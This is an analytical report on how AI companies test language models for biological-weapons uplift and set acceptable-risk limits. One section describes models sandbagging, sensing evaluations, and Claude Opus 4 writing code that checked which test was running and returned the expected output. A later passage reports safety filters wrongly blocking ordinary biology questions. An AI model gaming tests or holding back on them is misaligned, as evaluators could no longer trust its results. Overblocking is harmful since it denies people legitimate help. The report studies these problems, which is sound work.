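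Red-teaming can uncover an ability that nobody thought to write a question about, and it gives reasons as well as results. It is a poor guide to how much a novice would gain, because a specialist notices a wrong answer and asks again. The results also depend on which experts take part. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used more than a dozen experts, whose median rating of the model's help was 2 out of 4, according to an outside summary of the system card, *Section 2*. For Mythos 5.1, the company may have used fewer than ten, and only three assessed chemical weapons, as the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out. With so few people, one unusually cautious or relaxed expert could change the conclusion.

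### Trials on a computer

An uplift trial, unlike red-teaming, has a control group. In Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 times for the older Sonnet 3.7. The company had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

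Ho and Berg could not tell where these cut-offs came from. They also noticed that the upper cut-off, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached it, because the highest possible score is only four times the control group's. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or the range of possible scores, so outsiders cannot check whether scores can exceed 100%.

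The groups were also too small to give a precise result. Anthropic reports averages of 25% ± 13 for the internet group and 63% ± 13 for the Opus 4 group. If the ± figures describe the spread among the roughly nine people in each group, the true uplift could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 3.6 times. If they are margins of error on the averages, the range is wider. Both ranges include the lower cut-off of 2.8, so the trial could not establish whether Opus 4 was above or below it.

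Secondary accounts of Anthropic's system cards give other figures, 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, against a warning level of 2. The figure for Opus 4 cannot come from the planning trial, which produced 2.53. These accounts probably describe a separate virology trial that Anthropic ran for its upper threshold, so the difference between 2.53 and 1.97 is not evidence of a decline from one model to the next. A trial with a few dozen participants is also too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

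In a later trial of virology protocols, participants' work contained an average of 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, according to the same outside summary. Nobody produced a complete protocol with Mythos Preview. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 was newer and generally stronger. It may have been worse at this task, but the sets of participants may also have differed by chance. *CB Threat Models* reports that expert graders in another trial assessed plans for a biological catastrophe and judged none to be both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable.

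Few companies were running human uplift trials in 2025. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running one. Meta had run one for its older Llama 3 model. In RAND's trial of early 2024, teams with a language model planned attacks no better than teams without one. That trial was influential at the time, but the models it tested are now far out of date.

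A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices on eight sets of biological problems instead of attack plans, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. Another 47, who could program, each did the coding tasks either with language models or without them.

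Language models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may make the novices look better by comparison.

The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. The gain disappeared on one long virology task, where the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. Novices with the models scored 53% on it, and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of a model's benefit comes from finding the right paper.

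### A laboratory trial

A good plan does not show that its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site trial, which tested that ability in 153 novices more directly than any earlier study.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a group that had only the internet or to one that could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so they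 could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

On that measure, four people (5.2%) succeeded with a language model, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The other measures mostly favoured the models. On the task of growing cells, 69% of people succeeded with a model and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with a model also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

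Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models that outscore experts on VCT helped so little. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two-fifths of the participants who had a model never showed it a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it.

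The trial may overstate the models' practical value, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. It may also understate their value to a real attacker, who could have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and a newer model. The researchers warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why finding no difference does not prove safety

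This trial leaves open the possibility that language models help novices in the laboratory. The completion rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the true rate with a model could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. At the upper end, models would produce more than 100 extra successes for every 1,000 people who tried.

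The interval is wide because only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 19% of participants would succeed without a model and 40% with one. At the success rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

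The trial should make people less worried, but not by much. Suppose someone initially thought that a doubling of the odds and no effect were equally likely. A trial like this finds no significant difference 64% of the time if the odds have doubled, and about 95% of the time if nothing has changed. Learning only that the difference was not significant should therefore lower this person's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The exact counts lower it further, to about 30%, because the internet group did slightly better.

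Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together. They estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. This analysis is less reliable than the registered one because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished, but it uses far more of the trial's data and suggests a modest gain instead of none.

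Whether a range like this is reassuring depends on the limit used. Its upper end, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable for Opus 4 but above the limit of 2 given in accounts of its virology trial. A company could therefore use the same evidence to conclude that the models had not crossed the line under the first limit, but not under the second. Before a trial begins, the company should state the largest uplift it would accept, and it should clear a model only if the whole range falls below that limit.

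A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at these success rates would need well over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. Easier tasks or more time would also make the trial more decisive, because more participants would finish. Companies would have replaced the models being tested by the time such a trial ended.

### The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

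A company can rarely prove whether a model has crossed the line, so its decision depends on how it handles uncertainty. Anthropic faced this with Opus 4, whose test results conflicted.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 | Better on 17 |
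| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Two long virology tasks done by the model alone | Below 50% rules the model out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed cut-off | More risk in some areas, but critical errors remained |

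Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold. If it had required proof of a crossing, it could have argued that the model had not crossed most of its cut-offs. It found Sonnet 4 weak enough to rule out a crossing, and released that model under the ordinary standard. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* later described the decision on Opus 4 as precautionary.

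OpenAI reasoned in much the same way two months later. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It classified the model as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level.

In both cases the burden was on showing that the model was safe. This can be sensible. Suppose that safeguards cost a company $20 million in engineering and lost business, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause an expected $1 billion in harm. The safeguards are then worth having if the model has more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. A company that waited until it was 95% sure of the danger before adding them would accept far too much risk.

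Precaution also burdens people outside the company. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's filters blocked many ordinary biology questions when Claude Fable 5 launched, and that an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%. For about two months, many students and researchers lost access to low-risk help. A company that applies safeguards early should therefore keep testing so that it can narrow them when the evidence allows.

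Anthropic now treats even its small models as having crossed the lower threshold, so it has less reason to find out whether they have. It has shifted its focus to the CB-2 threshold, and it did not treat its doubts about Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as a reason to declare that threshold crossed.

### Epoch AI's criticism and the companies' case

Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests in June 2025, shortly after the release of Opus 4. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Models already scored near the maximum on most of the public benchmarks, and the companies had published too little about their other tests for anyone to judge them. None of the tests properly covered the hands-on work involved.

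Sceptics argue that making a weapon takes manual skill that people learn only by practice, and a well-equipped laboratory that is hard to assemble unnoticed. A written plan does not show whether someone has either. Ho and Berg think the objection about skill may be somewhat overstated, because virologists do not generally consider manual skill more important than other obstacles. They also note that many people already have access to laboratories. Hong and colleagues have since supplied some of the missing evidence on manual skill, which gives the sceptics some support.

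The review also found large differences in how many biological tests companies described. Anthropic described ten for Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Ho and Berg found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies seldom ran each other's private tests, so nobody could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

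The companies' best defence of their secrecy is that a detailed account of which dangerous tasks a model can do would help an attacker. Anthropic says it gives its complete assessment to the outside specialists who test its models before release. Ho and Berg accept part of this argument, but doubt that it explains everything the companies leave out. The range of possible scores in a trial, or how hard testers tried to get good answers from the model, would be of little use to a terrorist. They also point out that a company has an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and delay.

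Companies can also reply that the decision need not rest on a single test. Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence and admits that it does not know how far an uplift in a written trial applies in the real world. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund Hong and colleagues' study, so the industry has helped pay for research that could have embarrassed it. Ho and Berg themselves largely agreed with the decision on Opus 4. They thought the tests showed that the danger was plausible, and that this was enough to justify precautions. They suggested running more thorough trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every release.

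Since then, models have become too capable for more of the tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz supported releasing that model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to judge the next generation reliably.

### When a score misleads

A test can also give the wrong answer because the result depends on how hard the company tries to bring out the model's abilities. On a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considers the average more realistic, because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. An attacker with a laboratory might be able to find out by trying several.

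The review of the Mythos 5.1 card raises a similar concern, that the model might have scored higher on a test of designing genetic sequences if it had been given a larger budget. The model could use a million tokens, the units of text in which companies measure and price a model's work. The review puts the cost at $50 and estimates that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources.

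Safety training can lower a score too, because a refusal usually counts as a failure, so Anthropic tests a version without safeguards where it has one. Leaked answers can raise a score. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did well on some computational tasks meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, partly because they found or had memorized published results.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. If it deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, the company could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. In a programming exercise, Claude Opus 4 wrote code that checked which test was running and returned the result that test expected.

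Trials with people offer some protection against sandbagging. Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, most of them practical questions that any student might ask, and a model would have had to hold back consistently across all of them. A short set of questions about weapons is much easier to recognise as a test. A company that relies on automated tests for speed loses this protection.

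### The newest models

Anthropic's latest decisions rely heavily on comparisons between its models. The company ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5, then did the same for Sonnet 5.5 because that model is weaker on most tests. It used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, on the grounds that the model is not among its most capable. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about as high as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5.

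Comparison saves time, and it is reasonable if the weaker model is weaker at everything that matters. That is not guaranteed. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Comparison also repeats any mistake in the original judgement. If Anthropic had wrongly ruled out Opus 5.5, it would have ruled out Sonnet 5.5 on the same basis.

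Anthropic partly allows for this in its choice of safeguards. It gave Opus 5.5 broader restrictions than Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, covering biological research that could be used for good or harm. Mythos 5.1's reviewers say Anthropic did not ask outside organisations to check its biological conclusions about that model before release, although it did for some other risks. They also found no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, a period in which Anthropic released at least seven models.

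## Defining acceptable risk in numbers

Even a perfect test would show only what a model can do. To decide whether a release is acceptable, someone also has to estimate how much harm could follow and compare the estimate with a limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such limits in the frameworks of 12 companies. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity or described how it would set one. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

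### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm per year that would result over a very long time if conditions stayed the same. For one type of attack, it is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and by the harm per success.

Anterola and colleagues calculate this for each type of attack and add up the results. They define AI's contribution as the difference between the totals with and without AI.

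An AI model can raise any of the three factors. If it raised each by 50%, expected harm would be about 3.4 times as high, but a test of any single factor would show at most a 50% increase.

The total number of expected deaths depends on which types of attack it includes. In an invented example, novices make 200 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. Expert teams make one attempt a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The novices account for 20 expected deaths a year and the experts for 1,000. A company that studied only novices would miss 98% of the expected deaths.

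Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for the release condition. The factor is 1 for a public service and lower for trusted access, but it can be higher than 1 for open weights. They had to choose the values themselves because there is little public data on how often vetting fails or people get past a model's safeguards.

### Stages and alternative routes

An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every necessary stage, so its overall chance of success is found by multiplying together the chance of completing each stage given success at all the earlier ones.

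Suppose an attack must succeed at four stages, with chances of 80%, 10%, 10% and 20%. The overall chance of success is 16 in 10,000. If an AI model raises the chance at the first stage from 80% to 100%, the overall chance rises by a quarter, to 20 in 10,000. If it instead raises the chance at the second stage by the same 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, the overall chance triples to 48 in 10,000. A model that scores highly on a test of an easy stage may therefore add little to the overall risk.

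At some stages, an attacker can choose between several routes and needs only one to work. If there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries all three has a 27% chance of getting through that stage. An analyst who counted only one route would underestimate the risk of the whole attack by a factor of 2.7. Closing one route would still leave a 19% chance, because the attacker could try the other two.

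Multiplying average chances can mislead too, because a team that is good at one stage is often good at the next. If half of all teams have a 90% chance of success at each of two stages and the other half have a 10% chance, the average at each stage is 50%. Multiplying the averages suggests that 25% of teams complete both stages, but 41% do, nearly all of them from the stronger half. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating the chances separately for each type of attacker.

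### What experts expect

There is little experience from which to estimate these factors, so researchers ask experts. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the survey, summarises the answers in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

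Since every epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people, multiplying the probability by 100,000 gives a minimum for expected deaths.

| Scenario | Median expert's probability for the year | Minimum expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
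| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% | 400 |

The experts considered the safeguards only in the scenarios about making a virus, so the fall to 0.4% is from 1.25%, not from 1.5%. The safeguards were closed weights, protection against attempts to bypass a model's refusals, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together they removed about 90% of the increase in those scenarios. AI companies could not take credit for the whole reduction, since part of it would come from the suppliers.

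### Why these figures are not measurements

The figures of 300, 1,500 and 400 deaths are estimates calculated from opinions. There is no record of past attacks to check the probabilities against.

Individual estimates also vary widely around the median. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later Forecasting Research Institute survey of a different panel of 77 people. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. This panel's question counted accidents as well as attacks, and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage but killed fewer than 100,000 people.

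A government that trusts several experts equally should calculate expected deaths from the mean of their estimates, not the median. If five experts answered 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median would be 0.3% but the mean would be 2.3%. Using the mean would give a minimum of about 2,300 expected deaths instead of 300, mostly because of the expert who answered 10%.

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% also does not measure the effect of releasing a particular model. An expert who is told that AI matches top virologists may assume that other AI tools have also improved, and raise the estimate for that reason.

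The experts' other predictions are a reason for caution. Most thought AI would not match the virologists on a written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The later panel overestimated how well novices would do with AI in a laboratory. Its median forecast for the Active Site trial was that 27% of novices with a language model would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the trial and superforecasters the most accurate, although the groups were small.

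When the panel learned the result, its median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when the panel considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people with a language model succeeded, compared with 5% of those without one. A fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the perceived risk from the initial 0.3%, as one would expect if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

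### A model with explicit assumptions

A researcher can estimate each factor in a risk and multiply them, instead of asking for a single probability. Righetti (2025) did this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. He considered AI systems that taught an additional 10% of science graduates the necessary laboratory skills and helped them plan.

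| | Expected deaths a year without such AI | Expected deaths a year with it and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The ranges are meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. They are so wide that a decision-maker with a limit of 50,000 deaths a year could either release or withhold the AI systems, depending on which part of the range they used.

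The agreement between Righetti and his reviewers is some evidence that he did not choose extreme assumptions. But the reviewers put their own numbers into his model, so if it left out an important obstacle or type of attack, their answers would have the same error. Righetti also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The main advantage of such a model is that critics can say exactly where they disagree. A sceptic might accept the estimate of how many people have the skills but think far fewer of them would try than the model assumes. Righetti has published a calculator in which readers can change each assumption.

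Righetti values the additional 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion and says this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. His figure and the definition are not quite comparable, because the figure accounts for probability while the definition describes the size of an outcome. A major epidemic would meet the definition whether its chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion, so the definition alone is not enough to judge whether a release is acceptable.

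### How other industries set limits

Regulators of dangerous industries have set numerical limits on risk for decades. Koessler and colleagues give examples from aviation and nuclear power. In the United States, failures that prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

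The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, explains the reasoning behind such bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Above the upper limit, HSE treats a risk as unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the lower limit, it does not usually ask for further action. Between the limits, people may run the risk only if they keep it as low as reasonably practicable, a principle known as ALARP. They must add safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

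If a life is worth about $8 million, as Righetti's figures imply, ALARP clearly requires a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and prevents 10 expected deaths. A company could reasonably refuse a safeguard that prevents the same number of deaths but costs $5 billion, more than 60 times its benefit. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and fear that it stifles innovation. Its advantage is that a company cannot stop reducing risk as soon as it gets below the limit.

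HSE also considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years. Although industrial safety is an established field, HSE based this limit on a judgement about the risk that British society had been prepared to tolerate around the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

To cover accidents of other sizes, regulators draw an F–N curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. If the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, extending HSE's criterion allows one accident that kills at least 100,000 people every 10 million years. If it is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths, as in Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites, extending the same criterion allows one every 20 billion years. The steeper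 curve reflects the view that one disaster killing 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents killing one person each.

### Applying these limits to biological attacks

These methods were designed for accidents at known sites. An AI-assisted biological attack would be deliberate, could affect the whole world, and would have no close precedent.

Unlike a machine part, an attacker may respond to a safeguard by looking for a way around it. The number of attempts can also change with publicity or politics. Analysts still estimate the risk of terrorism, including bombs on aircraft and nuclear attacks. However, Righetti points out that two experts on nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached very different conclusions with similar models.

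Limits on the risk to an individual are unsuitable for a global danger. A risk of death of 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for someone living near a nuclear plant. Applied to 8 billion people, that limit would permit 8,000 deaths a year, and the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 would permit 800,000. The 300 expected deaths in the survey amount to 1 in 27 million per person, so a 0.3% annual chance of a catastrophe would count as negligible under an individual limit.

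The F–N curve takes proper account of large disasters, but extending it from 50 deaths to 100,000 takes it far beyond the accidents it was designed for. The survey's 0.3% is 30,000 times the frequency at 100,000 deaths on the less steep of the two curves. That does not prove the risk intolerable, because HSE's criterion applies to one site and the survey covers the whole world.

The lack of precedent is probably the hardest problem. Nuclear meltdowns are rare too, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure how reliable they are. Researchers can test some stages of a biological attack with harmless materials, but they can't test how many people will want to carry one out in 2028.

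The existing numbers therefore do not apply to AI models, but parts of the method do. A government could set an upper limit, a lower limit and an ALARP duty between them before anyone asks to release a model. The ALARP duty would be the easiest to adopt, because a company can often judge whether a cheap safeguard is worth having without knowing whether the total risk is 100 or 10,000 expected deaths a year.

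### From a limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend turning a risk limit into a capability threshold. To do this, a company would model how AI could lead to harm and use the result to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

For example, a company might accept no more than 100 additional expected deaths a year. If it assumes 50 attempts a year and 100,000 deaths per success, its model must not raise each attempt's chance of success by more than 1 in 50,000. No trial could detect such a small change in the chance of a complete attack. The company could instead test one laboratory stage and assume a combined chance of success at all the others.

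| Assumed chance of completing all other stages | Largest acceptable increase at the tested stage |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 percentage points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 percentage points |

The middle assumption gives a threshold that a company could in principle use, but the Active Site trial was too small to reliably detect even an increase of about five points. The threshold also changes tenfold from one row to the next, and nobody knows which row is right.

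A company that converts a risk threshold into a capability threshold still faces uncertainty, but deals with it earlier, so outsiders can examine the assumptions before a particular product depends on them. If the company instead estimated the risk a week before a launch and got 120 deaths against a limit of 100, it could reduce the assumed number of attempts from 50 to 40. The estimate would fall to 96, and few people could prove the new assumption wrong.

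Koessler and colleagues see this incentive to produce low estimates as one of the main objections to risk thresholds. They also recognise that a general-purpose technology can cause harm in too many ways to model them all. They think a risk estimate should inform a decision but not determine it. For instance, if the estimate exceeded the limit, the company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

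Risk thresholds still have advantages over capability thresholds. A company can measure biological and cyber risks in the same unit, so it can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. A limit set in advance also makes it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. A company that thinks in terms of probability is also less likely to restrict a model merely because someone can imagine a way to misuse it.

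### Why biology has no agreed number

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence for a common biological threshold, but they did propose thresholds for cyber attacks. They could start from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Researchers can also test AI models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The lowest threshold Anterola and colleagues propose is reached when a model sometimes completes the whole attack.

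Biology has no equivalent. No attack of the kind that worries the companies has succeeded in modern times, so there are no data on attempts, success or harm to check a model against. No available test covers the whole process in a way that outsiders can repeat. Anterola and colleagues also found no published set of expert estimates that covers every stage, has a clear baseline and is trusted by several companies.

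The proposed threshold depends on expert estimates for each stage of an attack, which do not yet exist. Once they do, a computer would combine them thousands of times, each time drawing different values from the experts' ranges. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, at least a tenth of these simulations showed it more than doubling the chance of a successful attack. The improvement would have to come from the stages that now stop most attackers, because models already do well at the easier ones.

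Choosing a tenth is precautionary because it would trigger safeguards even if 90% of the simulations showed a smaller effect. But the method cannot remove a mistake that every expert shares, such as overestimating how hard a stage is, because every simulation would contain it.

Failing to find a number is not evidence that the risk is small. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and better design tools may be weakening the physical obstacles. A number validated by attacks would come too late to be useful, so any limit a government sets now has to be provisional.

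### Building better risk models

For their method, Anterola and colleagues rely on work by Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The method has six steps:

1. Define the scenarios, including who attacks and how.
2. Model the steps from the attempt to the harm.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose test results that indicate AI's contribution.
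5. Estimate how much AI changes each part of the model.
6. Combine the results, with their uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues get their estimates from human experts and from AI models that play the part of experts. The humans take part in a Delphi study, in which they give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. AI models can easily supply many more estimates. But the models were trained on largely the same published material, so agreement among a hundred simulated experts is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent people. It is also uncomfortable to let AI models help estimate how dangerous AI models are.

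Researchers do not agree on which method is best. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and the field has no consensus on its meaning. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use methods that assume people can list most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption is more reasonable for a reactor than for a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes.

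Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals. The first takes a limited number of scenarios, such as a particular type of attacker with a particular aim, and estimates the risk of each. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. A network can represent the fact that the same skilled team is likely to succeed at several stages, and researchers can update it when a new test result arrives. But it needs many more probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate well.

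Scenarios are easier to explain and probably the better starting point for biology, where each additional probability would be another guess. But the total includes only the attacks somebody thought of. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation and permanent institutions to keep the models up to date. They also want tiered disclosure, so that more people can examine a model without everyone seeing its sensitive details.

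### Setting a limit for people who never agreed to it

Better models would improve the estimate, but they could not determine how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on values. The people who would bear the risk have had almost no say in that decision.

Other fields already take consent into account when they set risk limits. Someone who works at a chemical plant has some choice about the job and is paid for it, while a neighbour may have neither choice nor pay. HSE therefore tolerates a risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, ten times its limit for the public. Most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would be in the neighbour's position, and many would never have used the model.

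It is impossible to ask all 8 billion people for consent, and requiring it would give each of them a veto. Koessler and colleagues would prefer that regulators set the limit. Regulators could consult the public first, as American nuclear regulators did for their safety goals, and voters can at least remove an elected government. However, the risk allowed by a limit set in Washington would also fall on the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States and cannot vote there.

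An international agreement would be fairer but could take many years. In the meantime, companies could publish provisional limits and ask outsiders to comment on them. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign of companies seeking outside guidance or public input on their risk tolerance. A company that announced it would accept 10 expected deaths a year might face hostile headlines and lawsuits, which gives it a reason to stay vague. But without a number, nobody can argue that the company already accepts too much risk or notice when it starts accepting more.

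Fairness also depends on more than the average number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits where they could affect schools, hospitals or prisons. By the same reasoning, a limit on biological risk should account for countries with few hospitals and little access to vaccines. These countries would probably suffer more from an epidemic than the countries where most AI companies make their money.

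### Dividing a risk allowance

If a government decided that AI may add at most 100 expected deaths a year, it would still have to decide how many of those each company could add. With five developers offering four models each, an equal division would allow five deaths per model. If each model could add the full 100, the total allowed would be 2,000.

Regulators can often treat each chemical plant separately, because two distant plants endanger different people. But every AI model that could help start an epidemic exposes everyone to risk. The risk limit for each model therefore needs to fall as the number of models grows, or the total risk will rise even if every company obeys the rules.

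The risks from different models also do not simply add up. If an attacker could get the same help from two models, having both available might be little riskier than having one. In other cases, several models are riskier than one. If each of ten models has an independent 1% chance of failing to refuse, an attacker who asks all ten will get help from at least one nearly 10% of the time. How to account for risk that rivals already create when judging a company is a separate dispute about marginal risk.

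Dividing the allowance equally would be simple, but it would allow a little-used model as much risk as one with a billion users. Shares based on use would favour the largest companies. A government could auction the shares, as some do with pollution permits, but the richest companies might buy most of them. If it gave them free to existing developers, there might be none left for new companies. A sensible scheme would probably reserve some shares for newcomers and let shares expire.

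Expiry would be hard to apply to open weights because a developer cannot recall them. The model would keep taking up part of the allowance for years, and that amount might grow as users improved the model.

No government could administer such a scheme precisely with today's estimates. A rough total would still be useful because it would show whether 20 releases that each look acceptable are acceptable together.

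### Very large but unlikely harms

An expected-harm calculation can depend almost entirely on its least certain estimate. An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people adds 100 expected deaths a year, while one with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing a billion adds 1,000. If the true probability of the second attack were a hundred times lower, the total would fall from 1,100 to 110.

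Experts do disagree by that much. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament. Biological risk experts gave a median probability of 3% for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, and superforecasters gave 0.8%, about a fourfold difference. For human extinction from engineered pathogens, the medians were 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold difference. The two groups disagreed most about the worst outcome, which has the largest effect on expected harm.

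One response is to ignore any probability below a certain level. This keeps every decision from being based on speculative disasters, but small risks accumulate. If a regulator ignored annual risks below 1 in a million, it could approve 1,000 releases that each carried an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. If the risks were independent, the chance of a disaster would be about 1 in 2,000 a year.

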